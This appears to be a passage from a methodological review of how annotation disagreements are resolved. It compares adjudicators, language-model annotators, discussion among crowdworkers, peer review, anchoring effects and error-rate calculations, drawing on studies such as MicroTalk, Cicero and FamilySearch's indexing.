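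These figures suggest that a panel doesn't need to meet, but they may overstate the match. The kappa is quadratically weighted, so a difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one, and near misses lower it only slightly. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the consensus, although it missed 25 of 210 cases of moderate or worse disease.

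Two of the online panels judged only the overall severity, and the other two used a rubric based on features of the image. Panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree, but it made no clear difference to the grades (the kappas were 0.921 and 0.963 with it, and 0.943 and 0.948 without it). The rubric probably reduced the number of rounds because graders could see which features they disagreed on, such as a haemorrhage that only one of them had recorded, and so knew where to look. They couldn't learn this from seeing only that one had chosen "mild" and the other "moderate".

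### Mistakes that annotators share

Adjudicators usually look only at disputed items, and Klie and colleagues note that software can accept the others automatically. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Keyword*, also checked the undisputed items. Their dataset contains 1,000 Arabic posts that use a word for anxiety or worry. Two annotators sorted the posts into personal feelings, political concern, advice, religion, humour and a category for everything else. They agreed on 51.1% of posts, with a kappa of 0.38. One of the researchers then reviewed all 1,000 posts and proposed a label for each. A second researcher checked the proposals, and the two settled their differences by discussion.

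Of the 489 disputed posts, the final label matched the first annotator's in 33.5%, the second's in 50.1% and neither in 16.4% (80 posts). An adjudicator who had to pick one of the two existing labels could not have reached the final label on those 80 posts.

The reviewers also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed, or 23.5%. Most of these changes involved the residual category. The guidelines mentioned news reports under that category, but also told annotators to label concern about political events as political. The reviewers moved 96 of the 189 posts that both annotators had called residual, 57 of them to political concern. In the other five categories, they changed only 24 of 322 agreed labels, or 7%. Projects with clearer guidelines would therefore probably find errors in less than 23.5% of agreed labels.

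Ibrahim and colleagues scored the same answers from Fanar-C-2-27B, a language model designed for Arabic, against the labels from before and after the review of agreed posts. The corrections raised the model's measured accuracy from 73.1% to 79.8%. The reviewers had not seen the answers, so they could not have favoured the model.

Other projects let the tested system determine which labels an adjudicator reviews. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing software that analyses eye images. Of these, 29 had only one human grader, and some of those single-grader studies adjudicated the cases on which the grader and the software disagreed. This favours the software, because the adjudicator can raise its score by replacing the human's label with the software's, but never examines the cases in which both made the same mistake.

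Reviewing every item doesn't make the labels certain. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the written guidelines and a random sample of 200 posts to another annotator, who matched 75.5% of the final labels listed as verified consensus but only 43.6% of those listed as adjudicated. One possible reason is that the second reviewer saw each proposed label before judging it, so the two reviewers may have agreed too readily. Another is that disputed posts are harder for everyone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently.

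Agreement that low means a different adjudicator would have decided many of the items differently, which can't be seen from a single senior judge's labels. Seniority also doesn't help decide an item that has two valid labels, such as the remark about the agent.

### Language models as annotators and adjudicators

Human adjudicators can work on larger datasets if language models provide the first labels. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Peerify* to check 800 claims that referees had made about scientific papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. When the models disagreed, a person saw the claim, the evidence and the two labels, which were shown in random order without the models' names. The person could choose either label or a different one.

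The researchers ran the procedure twice, once with the authors' replies to the referees as evidence and once with the papers. The models agreed on 60.0% of claims in the first run and 57.4% in the second, so the person had to decide roughly 40%. Both models were wrong on 8.1% of the disputed claims in the first run and 10.3% in the second.

Two other people labelled 300 of the claims from scratch, and their agreed labels matched the procedure's on 90.3%. That is encouraging, but the figure appears to include claims the human adjudicator decided, so it doesn't show how often the models were right when they agreed. In those cases, the procedure accepts their label without a human check.

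The two runs used the same claims, models and rules but different evidence, and their final labels matched on only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%). Chance alone would produce a match on 20.4%, given how often each run used each label. Much of the difference comes from claims that the papers could not settle. In the run based on papers, 359 claims were labeled as not determined, against 84 in the run based on replies. Even a careful adjudication procedure cannot make labels comparable if the adjudicators use different evidence.

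A language model can also be the adjudicator. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) tests this on restaurant and laptop reviews. Three models labelled the opinions in each sentence. For "lobster ravioli was very salty", the labels should be the target "lobster ravioli", the opinion "salty", a negative sentiment and, in a harder version of the task, a category such as food quality. The best of the three models then read the sentence and all three sets of labels and wrote a final set. Labelling a sentence three times and adjudicating it cost 1.7 to 3.6 cents, compared with about 55 cents for one crowdworker's labels.

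On the harder task, the adjudicator beat every voting rule. With the largest models (about 30 billion parameters), it scored an F1 of 40.5 on restaurant reviews, against 27.3 for the best vote and 28.4 for the best single annotator. Voting works poorly here because annotators seldom agree on all four parts of an opinion. The adjudicator could reread the sentence, and a third of the opinions it recorded contained something that no annotator had proposed. The researchers had also tuned its instructions on additional examples with reference labels, an advantage the voting rules lacked, so some of its gain may reflect familiarity with the dataset's conventions.

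On the simpler task with the largest models, the adjudicator performed best on two of four datasets, and a vote that kept only identical answers performed best on the other two. A 14-billion-parameter adjudicator did worse than the best annotator on all four. Replacing it with a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering improved the results, so size was not the main problem.

The freedom to go beyond the annotators' labels can also lead to errors. The guidelines for the simpler task allow only words that appear in the sentence. For "It arrived so fast and customer service was great", one model gave "delivery" as the target of "fast", although the word is not there. The strict vote would have dropped this label because no other annotator proposed it, but the adjudicator, which was the same model that had proposed it, kept it. Negi and colleagues acknowledge that an adjudicator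 that also annotates may favour its own labels. The same risk arises when a project promotes its best human annotator to adjudicator.

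## Discussion among the annotators

Annotators can also settle a dispute without an adjudicator. They exchange reasons, and each then decides whether to change their own label. Panels of specialists sometimes confer this way, but the main experiments have used crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online.

Discussion can correct a mistake that most annotators share, whereas majority voting cannot. But annotators may defer to a confident colleague who is wrong, which raises agreement without improving accuracy.

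### A written counterargument

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, split the exchange into three short tasks:

1. *Assess.* The annotator labels the item.
2. *Justify.* The annotator writes a reason for the label, unless the system already has one from somebody else.
3. *Reconsider.* If the system has a reason for the opposite label, the annotator reads it and then keeps or changes their answer.

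The annotators never met, so nobody had to wait for a partner. Their task was to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. The rules are not intuitive. Holding national office counts as having lived in the country, but working somewhere does not count as having lived there. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state" and the United States. A good argument for "yes" was that someone with a secretary of state must be a national leader, so the rule about national office applies. A weaker argument was "He was president", which relies on knowledge from outside the sentence.

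Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 sentences that earlier annotators had found especially hard. A majority vote was right on 58% of them and a statistical model of the Dawid-Skene type on 64%. Hiring more than three or four people per sentence barely helped, because most of them made the same mistake. For the same money, MicroTalk was right on 84%. Each task paid 5 cents, and the researchers simulated budgets of up to $1.20 per sentence, not counting training and screening. Annotators took a median of 25 minutes to finish all 20 sentences, compared with 15 minutes for labelling alone.

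The 84% also depended on who took part. In an early version, almost as many people gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. The researchers therefore kept only annotators whose explanations scored high on a test of reading level. In this group, accuracy rose from 63% before reconsidering to 78% afterwards.

A separate experiment on ten of the sentences suggests that writing a reason improves accuracy by itself. Annotators who only labelled were right 59% of the time. Those who knew they would have to justify their labels were right 66% of the time before they saw any counterargument, and 71% afterwards. However, Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

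In all 20 sentences the correct answer was "yes". The experiments therefore can't fully separate better reasoning from a growing readiness to say "yes".

### Live argument between two people

A stored argument can't be adapted to the particular mistake its reader has made. It also works poorly when there are many possible answers, because it would have to refute all the others. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) instead puts two annotators with different answers into a live chat. Either can end the conversation, and both can change their answers. The system then pairs each annotator with others who hold a different answer. Someone who has switched to a minority answer may next be paired with someone they used to agree with, so a correct answer can spread from one person to the whole group.

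Chen and colleagues first trained annotators to recognise good arguments and gave each rule a short name to cite in the chat. They had also tried MicroTalk's reading-level filter, but it did not improve the work. They then compared live argument with their own version of MicroTalk on 23 sentences, 20 of them from the earlier study.

| | Written counterargument | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12 | 38 |
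| Gain in average individual accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average time per exchange | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Pay per exchange | $0.05 | $0.50 |

The difference in accuracy is statistically significant, but one of the groups had only 12 people. Participants spent much of the extra time waiting for each other. Chen and colleagues estimate that live argument is still 5 points more accurate than written counterarguments after combining everyone's answers and allowing for its higher cost, because written counterarguments stop improving the result once enough people have taken part.

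The researchers also tested a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames, with seven to ten possible answers per question. In a simple training example, the answer had to relate to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" fails because it relates to "corporation", and "knot" fails because it is a unit of speed, which leaves "card". Twelve annotators answered seven such questions, and their accuracy rose after discussion from 66.7% to 98.8%, or from 56 to 83 of the 84 answers. But annotators who argue until they agree no longer give independent answers, so the result is better read as success on seven questions, all of which the researchers had written to have one best answer.

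Chen and colleagues recommend live argument between annotators for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. They suggest that buying more unchecked labels may be better value for ordinary training data.

### Which disputes discussion resolves

Both of these systems assume that every item has one correct answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let annotators conclude that a dispute could not be resolved. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. The more objective task was similar to MicroTalk's and used its sentences. In the more subjective one, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic.

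Annotators first labelled items alone and highlighted their evidence. The system then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups chatted under pseudonyms in two rounds, after which each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some people dropped out, so about a third of the 308 groups in the analysis had just two members.

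The study's statistics on 136 three-person discussions imply that the original majority persuaded the dissenter in about half of them (either 46% or 54%). In the rest, the annotators either reached no agreement or all adopted the dissenter's view. The study does not report how many ended each way, or the overall share of disputes resolved.

It does show what predicted resolution:

- **The reason for the dispute.** Groups were less likely to agree if members put the dispute down to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If the whole group blamed personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did.
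- **The size of the group.** The odds for three people were about half those for two. This may simply be because a third person also had to agree.
- **Who did the talking.** Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree. When they did agree, they were also less likely to be right.

The last finding surprised the researchers because people usually consider balanced discussion good. One possible explanation is that a person who has spotted the decisive detail writes more while explaining it.

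Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about where people had lived. People running an annotation project therefore can't tell from the type of task alone whether discussion will work. They can learn more by asking annotators why they disagree.

### Consensus as the goal

In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) argue that annotators should aim for complete agreement whenever a dataset is supposed to contain correct answers. In their view, disagreement usually means the task is badly designed or described. In one dataset they discuss, annotators had to say whether some, most or all missiles explode. The answer depends on whether the question is about missiles that actually explode or missiles that could, and the instructions should specify which.

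They reject the usual shortcuts for the same reason. Dropping disputed items leaves it unclear what a system should output for them. A majority vote, or a "dictator" with the final say, produces a label but hides the flaw in the instructions. Their alternative has six steps:

- **Step 0:** Define the research question and derive a labelling task from it.
- **Step 1:** Write the guidelines, preferably with the annotators, and include an "ambiguous" label so that nobody has to choose arbitrarily.
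- **Step 2:** Agree on what the key concepts mean.
- **Step 3:** Label the items independently.
- **Step 4:** Compare the labels.
- **Step 5:** Find the cause of each disagreement and deal with it.

In step 5, how annotators resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. They correct slips and inconsistent labels. If the guidelines are vague or the annotators have different background knowledge, they return to an earlier step. If they read the same passage differently, they try to persuade one another. After a major change to the guidelines, they relabel everything, including items they had agreed on, because they may have chosen the same label while understanding the task differently.

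Two academic teams used the procedure. One judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence about his theory of knowledge, and its kappa rose from 0.65 to 1. The other assessed the methods of journal articles and had a kappa of 0.71 before discussion. It attributed 62% of its disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21% to unclear instructions, 10% to differences in expertise and 7% to slips. This team had skipped step 2 and had not defined the term "wide-scope claims", and its kappa on two questions about such claims was only about 0.45.

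These cases support the claim that much disagreement has fixable causes, but they don't show that the agreed labels are correct. The procedure produces a kappa of 1 whenever it succeeds, and Oortwijn and colleagues had no independent answers to compare the labels with. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which covers contributions to a citizen consultation, does report accuracy. After a third of the work, four of the five annotators met to discuss difficulties and disputed items. Median accuracy at identifying statements, premises and solutions then rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but the mean rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, and practice alone might explain a gain of that size.

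The argument for consensus is weaker when people understand an item and still judge it differently. More precise instructions can make everyone apply the same standard of offensiveness, but someone has to choose the standard. Oortwijn and colleagues make an exception for projects that set out to collect different views. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) go further and favour approaches that preserve disagreement throughout the development of AI systems.

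### Choosing between more context and discussion

Discussion doesn't help when no annotator has enough information to judge an item. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) therefore measure ambiguity (how unsure each annotator is) separately from disagreement (how far the annotators differ from one another). Each annotator marks a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point.

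Annotators give each rating as a range on a scale from 0 to 1, for example to show how toxic a comment is. Ambiguity is the average width of these ranges. To measure disagreement between two annotators, the method takes the share of one annotator's range that the other's covers, subtracts the share expected by chance (the width of the other's range), and reverses the sign so that a higher score means more disagreement.

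| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Comment 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.07 |

On comment 1, both annotators are fairly sure but disagree, so discussion would help more. On comment 2, both are unsure, so they need more context, such as the comment it replies to. If an item scores high on both disagreement and uncertainty, the annotators need context before they discuss it.

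The disagreement score can be low even when two annotators are certain of opposite ratings, so they could miss out on a discussion. If A had marked 0.10 to 0.11 and B 0.90 to 0.91, the score would be only 0.01, because the formula's expected overlap for such narrow ranges is almost zero.

Small groups of annotators chat about a disputed item and write a guideline for similar cases instead of a label for that item. One such guideline is "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic". Other annotators then rate the items with the new guidelines in their instructions.

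Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 online comments and 50 word pairs that annotators rated for similarity. Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs among the most ambiguous 10% of items. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for comments and 22.2% for word pairs among the 10% with the most disagreement. These groups contain only about five items each, and extreme scores tend to shrink when remeasured. But the other remedy could have benefited from the same effect, and it produced no significant reduction.

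Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. Context reduced ambiguity overall but slightly increased average disagreement, and the guidelines had no significant overall effect on either measure. Some guidelines were too narrow to help with other items. Context could also make an item more ambiguous, as happened with the pair "bank" and "money" when the example sentence was about the bank of a river. In a simulation that gave each high-scoring item the remedy it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The study therefore supports choosing a remedy for the worst items more than it supports the system as a whole. It also measured only uncertainty, so it can't show whether the ratings became more accurate.

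### Whether people are persuaded or just give way

Higher agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the labels have improved. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, trainee annotators labelled messages, saw the reference labels and then revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns that the second figure reflects how they responded to the reference, not their independent reliability.

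Experts may also yield to one another. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, had three sleep technologists discuss 30 disputed segments of sleep recordings in person. They could declare a segment irresolvable, but they reached unanimous decisions on all 30. One technologist's original labels had a kappa of 0.02 with the final ones. This technologist may have been wrong about most of the segments or may have yielded to the other two, and nobody can tell which without an independent answer.

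The best evidence against mere conformity comes from the crowdworker study by Schaekermann and colleagues. On 25 sentences with known answers, annotators were significantly more accurate after discussion. Two comparison groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one after seeing how the others had voted and one without any new information, and neither improved detectably. If people had been following the majority, seeing the votes should have helped about as much as discussion. The comparison groups were small, though, with 26 and 24 people, and the scores left out labels that annotators had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

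The same study's evidence that its design discouraged groupthink is less convincing. The majority's answer prevailed in only about half of the three-person discussions, but the other half includes unresolved disputes, so the majority could still have won most of the discussions that ended in agreement. The researchers also offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct answer, which gave people a reason to agree.

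The results from Drapeau and colleagues also suggest that annotators weigh the arguments they read. In one experiment, 20% of annotators changed their answer after reading another crowdworker's argument. If annotators who were initially 66% accurate had switched at that rate whether they were right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen to about 60%. In the main test of counterarguments, accuracy rose to 71%, although those arguments came from the most accurate annotators.

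Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but a well-written argument can still mislead. When the researchers wrote the arguments, 46% of annotators changed their answer, yet the share of changes that ended in the correct answer was no higher. Chen and colleagues attributed 79% of the changed answers in their transcripts of the sentence task to people being convinced by an argument, but they had no category for people who had simply given in.

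Several features of these designs should reduce pressure to conform:

- Annotators label alone first, which leaves a record of what they thought before anyone influenced them.
- Pseudonyms hide seniority.
- A private final choice means that nobody has to back down in front of the group.
- An "irresolvable" option makes it acceptable not to agree, although the sleep technologists never used theirs.

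Schaekermann and colleagues used all four with their crowdworkers but did not test them separately, so it isn't clear which ones matter.

Annotators can also discuss their labels with a language model instead of a colleague. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) had annotators do this with a model that asks Socratic questions. The annotators don't have to wait for a partner or face pressure from a group, and Khadar and colleagues report higher accuracy on the task about where people had lived. However, an annotator might still defer to a model that seems knowledgeable.

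A more direct check is to give the result of the discussion to people who did not take part. In Chen and Zhang's study, the annotators who used the new guidelines had never met the people who wrote them. They had no colleague to defer to, so social pressure within the discussions can't explain the drop in disagreement on the most disputed items.

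## Peer review: a second annotator checks the first one's label

In peer review, one annotator labels an item, and a second annotator sees the item and its label, then accepts or changes the label. The reviewer checks every label, whereas an adjudicator usually handles only items with conflicting labels.

Independent double labelling also uses two people per item, but neither sees the other's label. The Missouri State Archives index historical records this way, according to FromThePage, a platform for volunteer transcription. If two volunteers' transcriptions match, the archive accepts them. Otherwise a third volunteer transcribes the record, and staff decide only if that version matches neither of the others.

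A reviewer's approval shows less about how often people disagree than two independent labels do, because the reviewer might have chosen a different label without seeing the first one. A reviewer who sees "I'm just mad at my agent" labeled "no" will probably find that reasonable and approve it. Nothing in the data will then suggest that "yes" was also a valid answer, whereas a majority vote at least produces a "yes" that the project can keep.

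Peer review is useful mainly because checking a label can be faster than writing a new one, especially when the label is long. Brumfield (2012) observes in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* that projects transcribing long prose texts mostly have volunteers revise a single version, because separate versions are hard to compare. Projects with short, structured records such as census entries more often compare independent transcriptions.

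### The FamilySearch experiment

FamilySearch is a genealogy organisation whose volunteers have copied names, dates and places from historical records into a searchable index. For years, two volunteers transcribed each batch of records independently, and a more experienced volunteer, the arbitrator, settled any differences. In *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories*, FamilySearch asked former arbitrators to return and invited volunteers who had indexed at least 2,000 records to become arbitrators.

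In *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing*, Hansen, Schone and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment that tested peer review as a replacement for independent transcription, the existing procedure. In peer review, one volunteer transcribed the records and another reviewed the result. This took significantly less volunteer time but was less accurate for certain fields of the record. A project could therefore use independent transcription for those fields and peer review for the rest.

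The researchers also found in FamilySearch's past data that two transcribers agreed more often when they were experienced and when the records were in their native language. Expertise matters more for peer review than for arbitration, because a peer reviewer may be no better at reading the handwriting than the original transcriber.

FamilySearch later switched to having one volunteer review another's batch, and it let anyone who had indexed 1,000 records review. Because every batch needed a review before publication, a backlog formed, which LDS365, a news site for members of the church that runs FamilySearch, put at more than 7.7 million records. Today, FamilySearch has AI software transcribe the records and asks volunteers to check the results, much as they once checked each other's work.

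### Errors and work under each design

Suppose annotators decide whether chatbot answers are dangerous, and 10% of first labels are wrong. A reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong labels (the catch rate) and mistakenly changes 1% of the correct ones. An arbitrator, when needed, is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that these rates are the same for every item and that people err independently.

- **Peer review.** The reviewer misses 30% of the wrong labels, which leaves 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0% of all items wrong. The reviewer also spoils 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. The total is 3.9%.
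- **Majority of three.** Exactly two annotators are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of items, and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. The total is 2.8%.
- **Two annotators and an arbitrator.** Both annotators are wrong on 0.1² = 1.0% of items, and the arbitrator never sees these because the labels match. They disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, of which the arbitrator gets 5% wrong, or 0.9% of all items. The total is 1.9%.

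| Design | Errors left | Labels per item | Additional work per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 10% | 1 | none |
| Peer review | 3.9% | 1 | 1 review |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 3 | none |
| Two annotators and an arbitrator | 1.9% | 2 | 0.18 arbitrations |

The majority vote needs a third label only when the first two annotators differ, because if they agree, a third can't change the outcome. Collecting labels this way takes an average of 2.18 per item and still leaves 2.8% errors. This is the arbitration design with an ordinary annotator as the arbitrator, so any advantage of arbitration depends on the arbitrator being more accurate than the annotators, which isn't guaranteed. In a 2021 thread on the FamilySearch Community forum, one volunteer recalled that arbitrators who had not read a project's instructions made many mistakes.

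How much work peer review saves depends on how long a review takes. If a review takes half as long as a label, and an arbitration takes as long as a label, peer review takes the time of 1.5 labels per item and arbitration takes 2.18. For 10,000 items, peer review saves the time of 6,800 labels but leaves 200 more errors. But for a yes-or-no question about a long chatbot answer, annotators spend most of their time reading, and the reviewer has to read the answer too. If a review takes as long as a label, peer review saves only about 8% of the work and still leaves twice as many errors as arbitration.

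The ranking also depends on the catch rate:

| Share of wrong labels the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9% |
| 40% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 3.9% |
| 81% | 2.8%, the same as a majority of three |
| 90% | 1.9%, the same as arbitration |
| 100% | 0.9% |

A reviewer who catches fewer than about 9% of the errors makes the labels worse, because the spoiled labels outnumber the corrected ones.

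The assumption that reviewers rarely spoil correct labels is just as important. Suppose the reviewer ignores the existing label, judges each item from scratch with the usual 10% error rate, and overwrites the first label whenever the two differ. This reviewer catches 90% of the errors but also spoils 10% of the correct labels, so 10% of the final labels are wrong, the same share as before the review. Peer review between equally able annotators reduces errors only if the reviewer needs a good reason to change the existing label. But a reviewer who defers to it too much will approve wrong labels.

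Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If the second annotator repeats half of the first one's mistakes instead of a tenth, both are wrong on 5% of items, and arbitration leaves 5.5% of items mislabeled. A reviewer who would have made half of the same mistakes probably can't catch more than half of them, so peer review leaves 5.9%. Arbitration loses most of its advantage in accuracy, and peer review may still be cheaper.

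### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In peer review, it can lead the second annotator to approve the first one's label.

The largest body of evidence comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In some cases, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compares second readers who could see that decision with those who could not, among 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, all of which sent conflicting decisions to arbitration. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see that decision were more likely to recall her too.

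Hiding the first reader's decision from the second lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when the second reader was not. Seeing the first decision therefore seems to have caused more false alarms. It also made the readers agree more often, so fewer cases went to the arbitrator.

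The evidence from screening conflicts on how blinding affects recalls. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and also found more cancers. Neither set of findings suggests that seeing a colleague's decision helps a reader detect cancer.

Research on copying data from paper forms also supports working independently. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers clinical trials of a treatment for intestinal worms, cites studies in which entering the data twice and comparing the versions prevented far more errors than checking a single version by eye.

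*Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription* found the opposite for handwritten letters about the abolition of slavery. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues split volunteers on Zooniverse, a platform for volunteer research, between two versions of a transcription project. In one, people transcribed each line without seeing anyone else's work. In the other, they could open earlier transcriptions of a line and submit one unchanged, edit it or write their own. In both versions, software then combined the transcriptions by taking the most common reading of each word.

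The researchers compared the results with an expert's transcription of 19 pages. The version with visible transcriptions was closer to the expert's text on 14 pages, further from it on four and equally close on one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02, apparently from a one-sided test). The volunteers working with visible transcriptions also finished all the letters in about nine months, by which time the other group had completed less than half.

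When volunteers in this group opened an earlier transcription, they submitted it unedited about 80% of the time. Approving a line is the right decision if the line is correct, so this figure doesn't by itself show passive approval. Seeing an earlier attempt can also help people decipher difficult handwriting. On one page, many volunteers who worked alone skipped the hardest lines. A colleague's label gives no comparable help to an annotator choosing between "dangerous" and "harmless", so the result probably applies more to long transcriptions than to short labels.

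The comparison also has weaknesses. The 19 pages came from only five letters. The site showed the version without visible transcriptions to everyone who had not logged in, so the two groups may have differed in experience. On some pages, the software garbled correct transcriptions by merging neighbouring lines. The result still held when Blickhan and colleagues left out the three most extreme pages.

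### Requiring a decision on every label

Making approval take some effort can discourage reviewers from approving labels passively. Berzak, Spadine and colleagues (2016), in *Universal Dependencies for Learner English*, did this for a treebank, a collection of sentences marked with the grammatical role of every word. Annotators gave each word in 5,124 sentences from English learners' essays two part-of-speech tags, a link to the word it depends on, and a label for the relation between them.

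Mistakes in the essays make some of these decisions hard. When a learner writes "I had to give to him water", an annotator could treat "him" as the indirect object of "give", as the learner presumably intended, or as the object of "to", as the learner wrote. The guidelines generally favour what the learner wrote.

Six students annotated the sentences without software suggestions, which might have influenced them. Each sentence then went to a randomly chosen reviewer, and neither student knew who the other was. A script placed a hash sign beside every word's annotation. The reviewer had to delete the sign to approve the annotation or write an alternative after it to reject the annotation, so leaving a word untouched did not count as approval.

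A third student, the judge, settled the disagreements, again without knowing whose work they were judging. Judges could side with the annotator or the reviewer, choose a different analysis, or correct mistakes that both had missed. If a sentence had more than one acceptable analysis, the judge recorded the alternatives in a separate field, so the treebank still has one reference label for each decision.

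Reviewers left 98.8% of the broader part-of-speech tags and 97.0% of the relation labels in the original sentences unchanged. Judges then left more than 99% of each type of annotation unchanged. The percentages are of words, and the average sentence has 19 words, so reviewers changed about one relation label in every two sentences. The work took more than 2,000 hours, including training, or about 23 minutes per sentence.

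Reviewers had to delete a hash sign for every word, but they could do so without thinking about the label. Deleting a symbol 97,000 times can become a habit, and the share of unchanged labels would look much the same if reviewers had worked that way.

### Two explanations for a high approval rate

Two recent datasets illustrate how hard approval rates are to interpret. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a panel of language models labeled 943 questions, each with a set of web documents, by how the documents related to one another. The five categories included "outdated information" and "conflicting opinions". Two people then reviewed each label and could keep or replace it. The reviewers kept 84.9% of the labels in one set of reviews and 94.9% in the other.

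The two sets of reviews rarely changed the same labels. The stricter set changed 142 labels and the more lenient one 48, but only 19 labels appear in both groups, so the lenient reviews approved 123 of the labels that the strict reviews had changed. Kappa for the decision to keep or change a label was only 0.13. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of "keep", which does make kappa unstable. Even so, the small overlap means that either the lenient reviews missed many errors or the strict ones changed many defensible labels.

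Agreement on the category was much higher, with matching labels on 787 records and a kappa of 0.77. But on 772 of those records, both people had kept the label they were shown, so these figures don't measure how often two people would choose the same category without seeing a label first. The project used the reviews only to estimate reliability and published the panel's labels unchanged.

For a separate set of test questions, one person reviewed each candidate, and a second person saw the complete review before accepting or editing it. Kappa exceeded 0.92 on all ten fields they filled in. In three batches, with 343 records in total, the second reviewers accepted every first review. Mishra and colleagues say the scores measure "verification consistency". Since these were different questions, the visible reviews may not account for all of the increase.

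*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) sent a label to an in-house expert only if no other rater had given a related one. At least three trained raters marked signals such as hesitation, interest and scepticism in recordings of conversations. If one rater marked "hesitation" where the others marked "uncertainty", the labels counted as related and were kept. When the expert reviewed a label, they could remove it, change it or add a missing one.

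In an audit, reviewers left 88.0% to 93.4% of annotations unchanged in three of the four groups of recordings, and 68.7% in the fourth, which contained the audio of long two-person conversations. The review hardly affected disagreement. When related labels count as partial agreement, disagreement in the fourth group fell from 0.433 to 0.418, and in one of the other groups it rose slightly.

Most annotations never reach the expert under this design, which partly explains the high share of unchanged labels. The expert also removed only 7% to 20% of the isolated labels they reviewed. Ravi and colleagues wanted to correct clear errors and keep reasonable differences, so the small effect on disagreement is not a failure. But they relied mainly on one reviewer and acknowledge that they can't separate that person's habits from real disagreement among the raters.

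An approval rate can't distinguish good labels from passive reviewing. Suppose that a reviewer keeps 95% of labels and spoils 1% of the correct ones. Two very different situations fit these figures:

| | Attentive reviewer | Passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels caught | 90% | 20% |
| Labels wrong before review | 4.5% | 21.1% |
| Labels changed | 5% | 5% |
| Labels wrong after review | 1.4% | 17.6% |

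### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A project can tell these situations apart by planting errors. Before the review, someone deliberately replaces the correct labels on some items with wrong ones and keeps a list. The share that the reviewer corrects is an estimate of the catch rate. Items with labels known to be correct provide the spoil rate in the same way. The share of labels that were wrong before the review is then:

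initial error rate = (share changed − spoil rate) / (catch rate − spoil rate)

This is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 4.5% for the attentive reviewer in the table and (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01) = 21.1% for the passive one. The shares in this formula should leave out the planted items, and the project has to restore the correct labels of those items afterwards.

Brumfield describes a similar project called Written Rummage. It paid crowdworkers about eight cents a page to transcribe nineteenth-century diaries, then asked others to proofread the transcriptions. Software first inserted extra words or characters into the transcriptions and recorded where they were. If the proofreader removed them, the project assumed that the other errors were gone too, or at least that the proofreader had made an honest effort.

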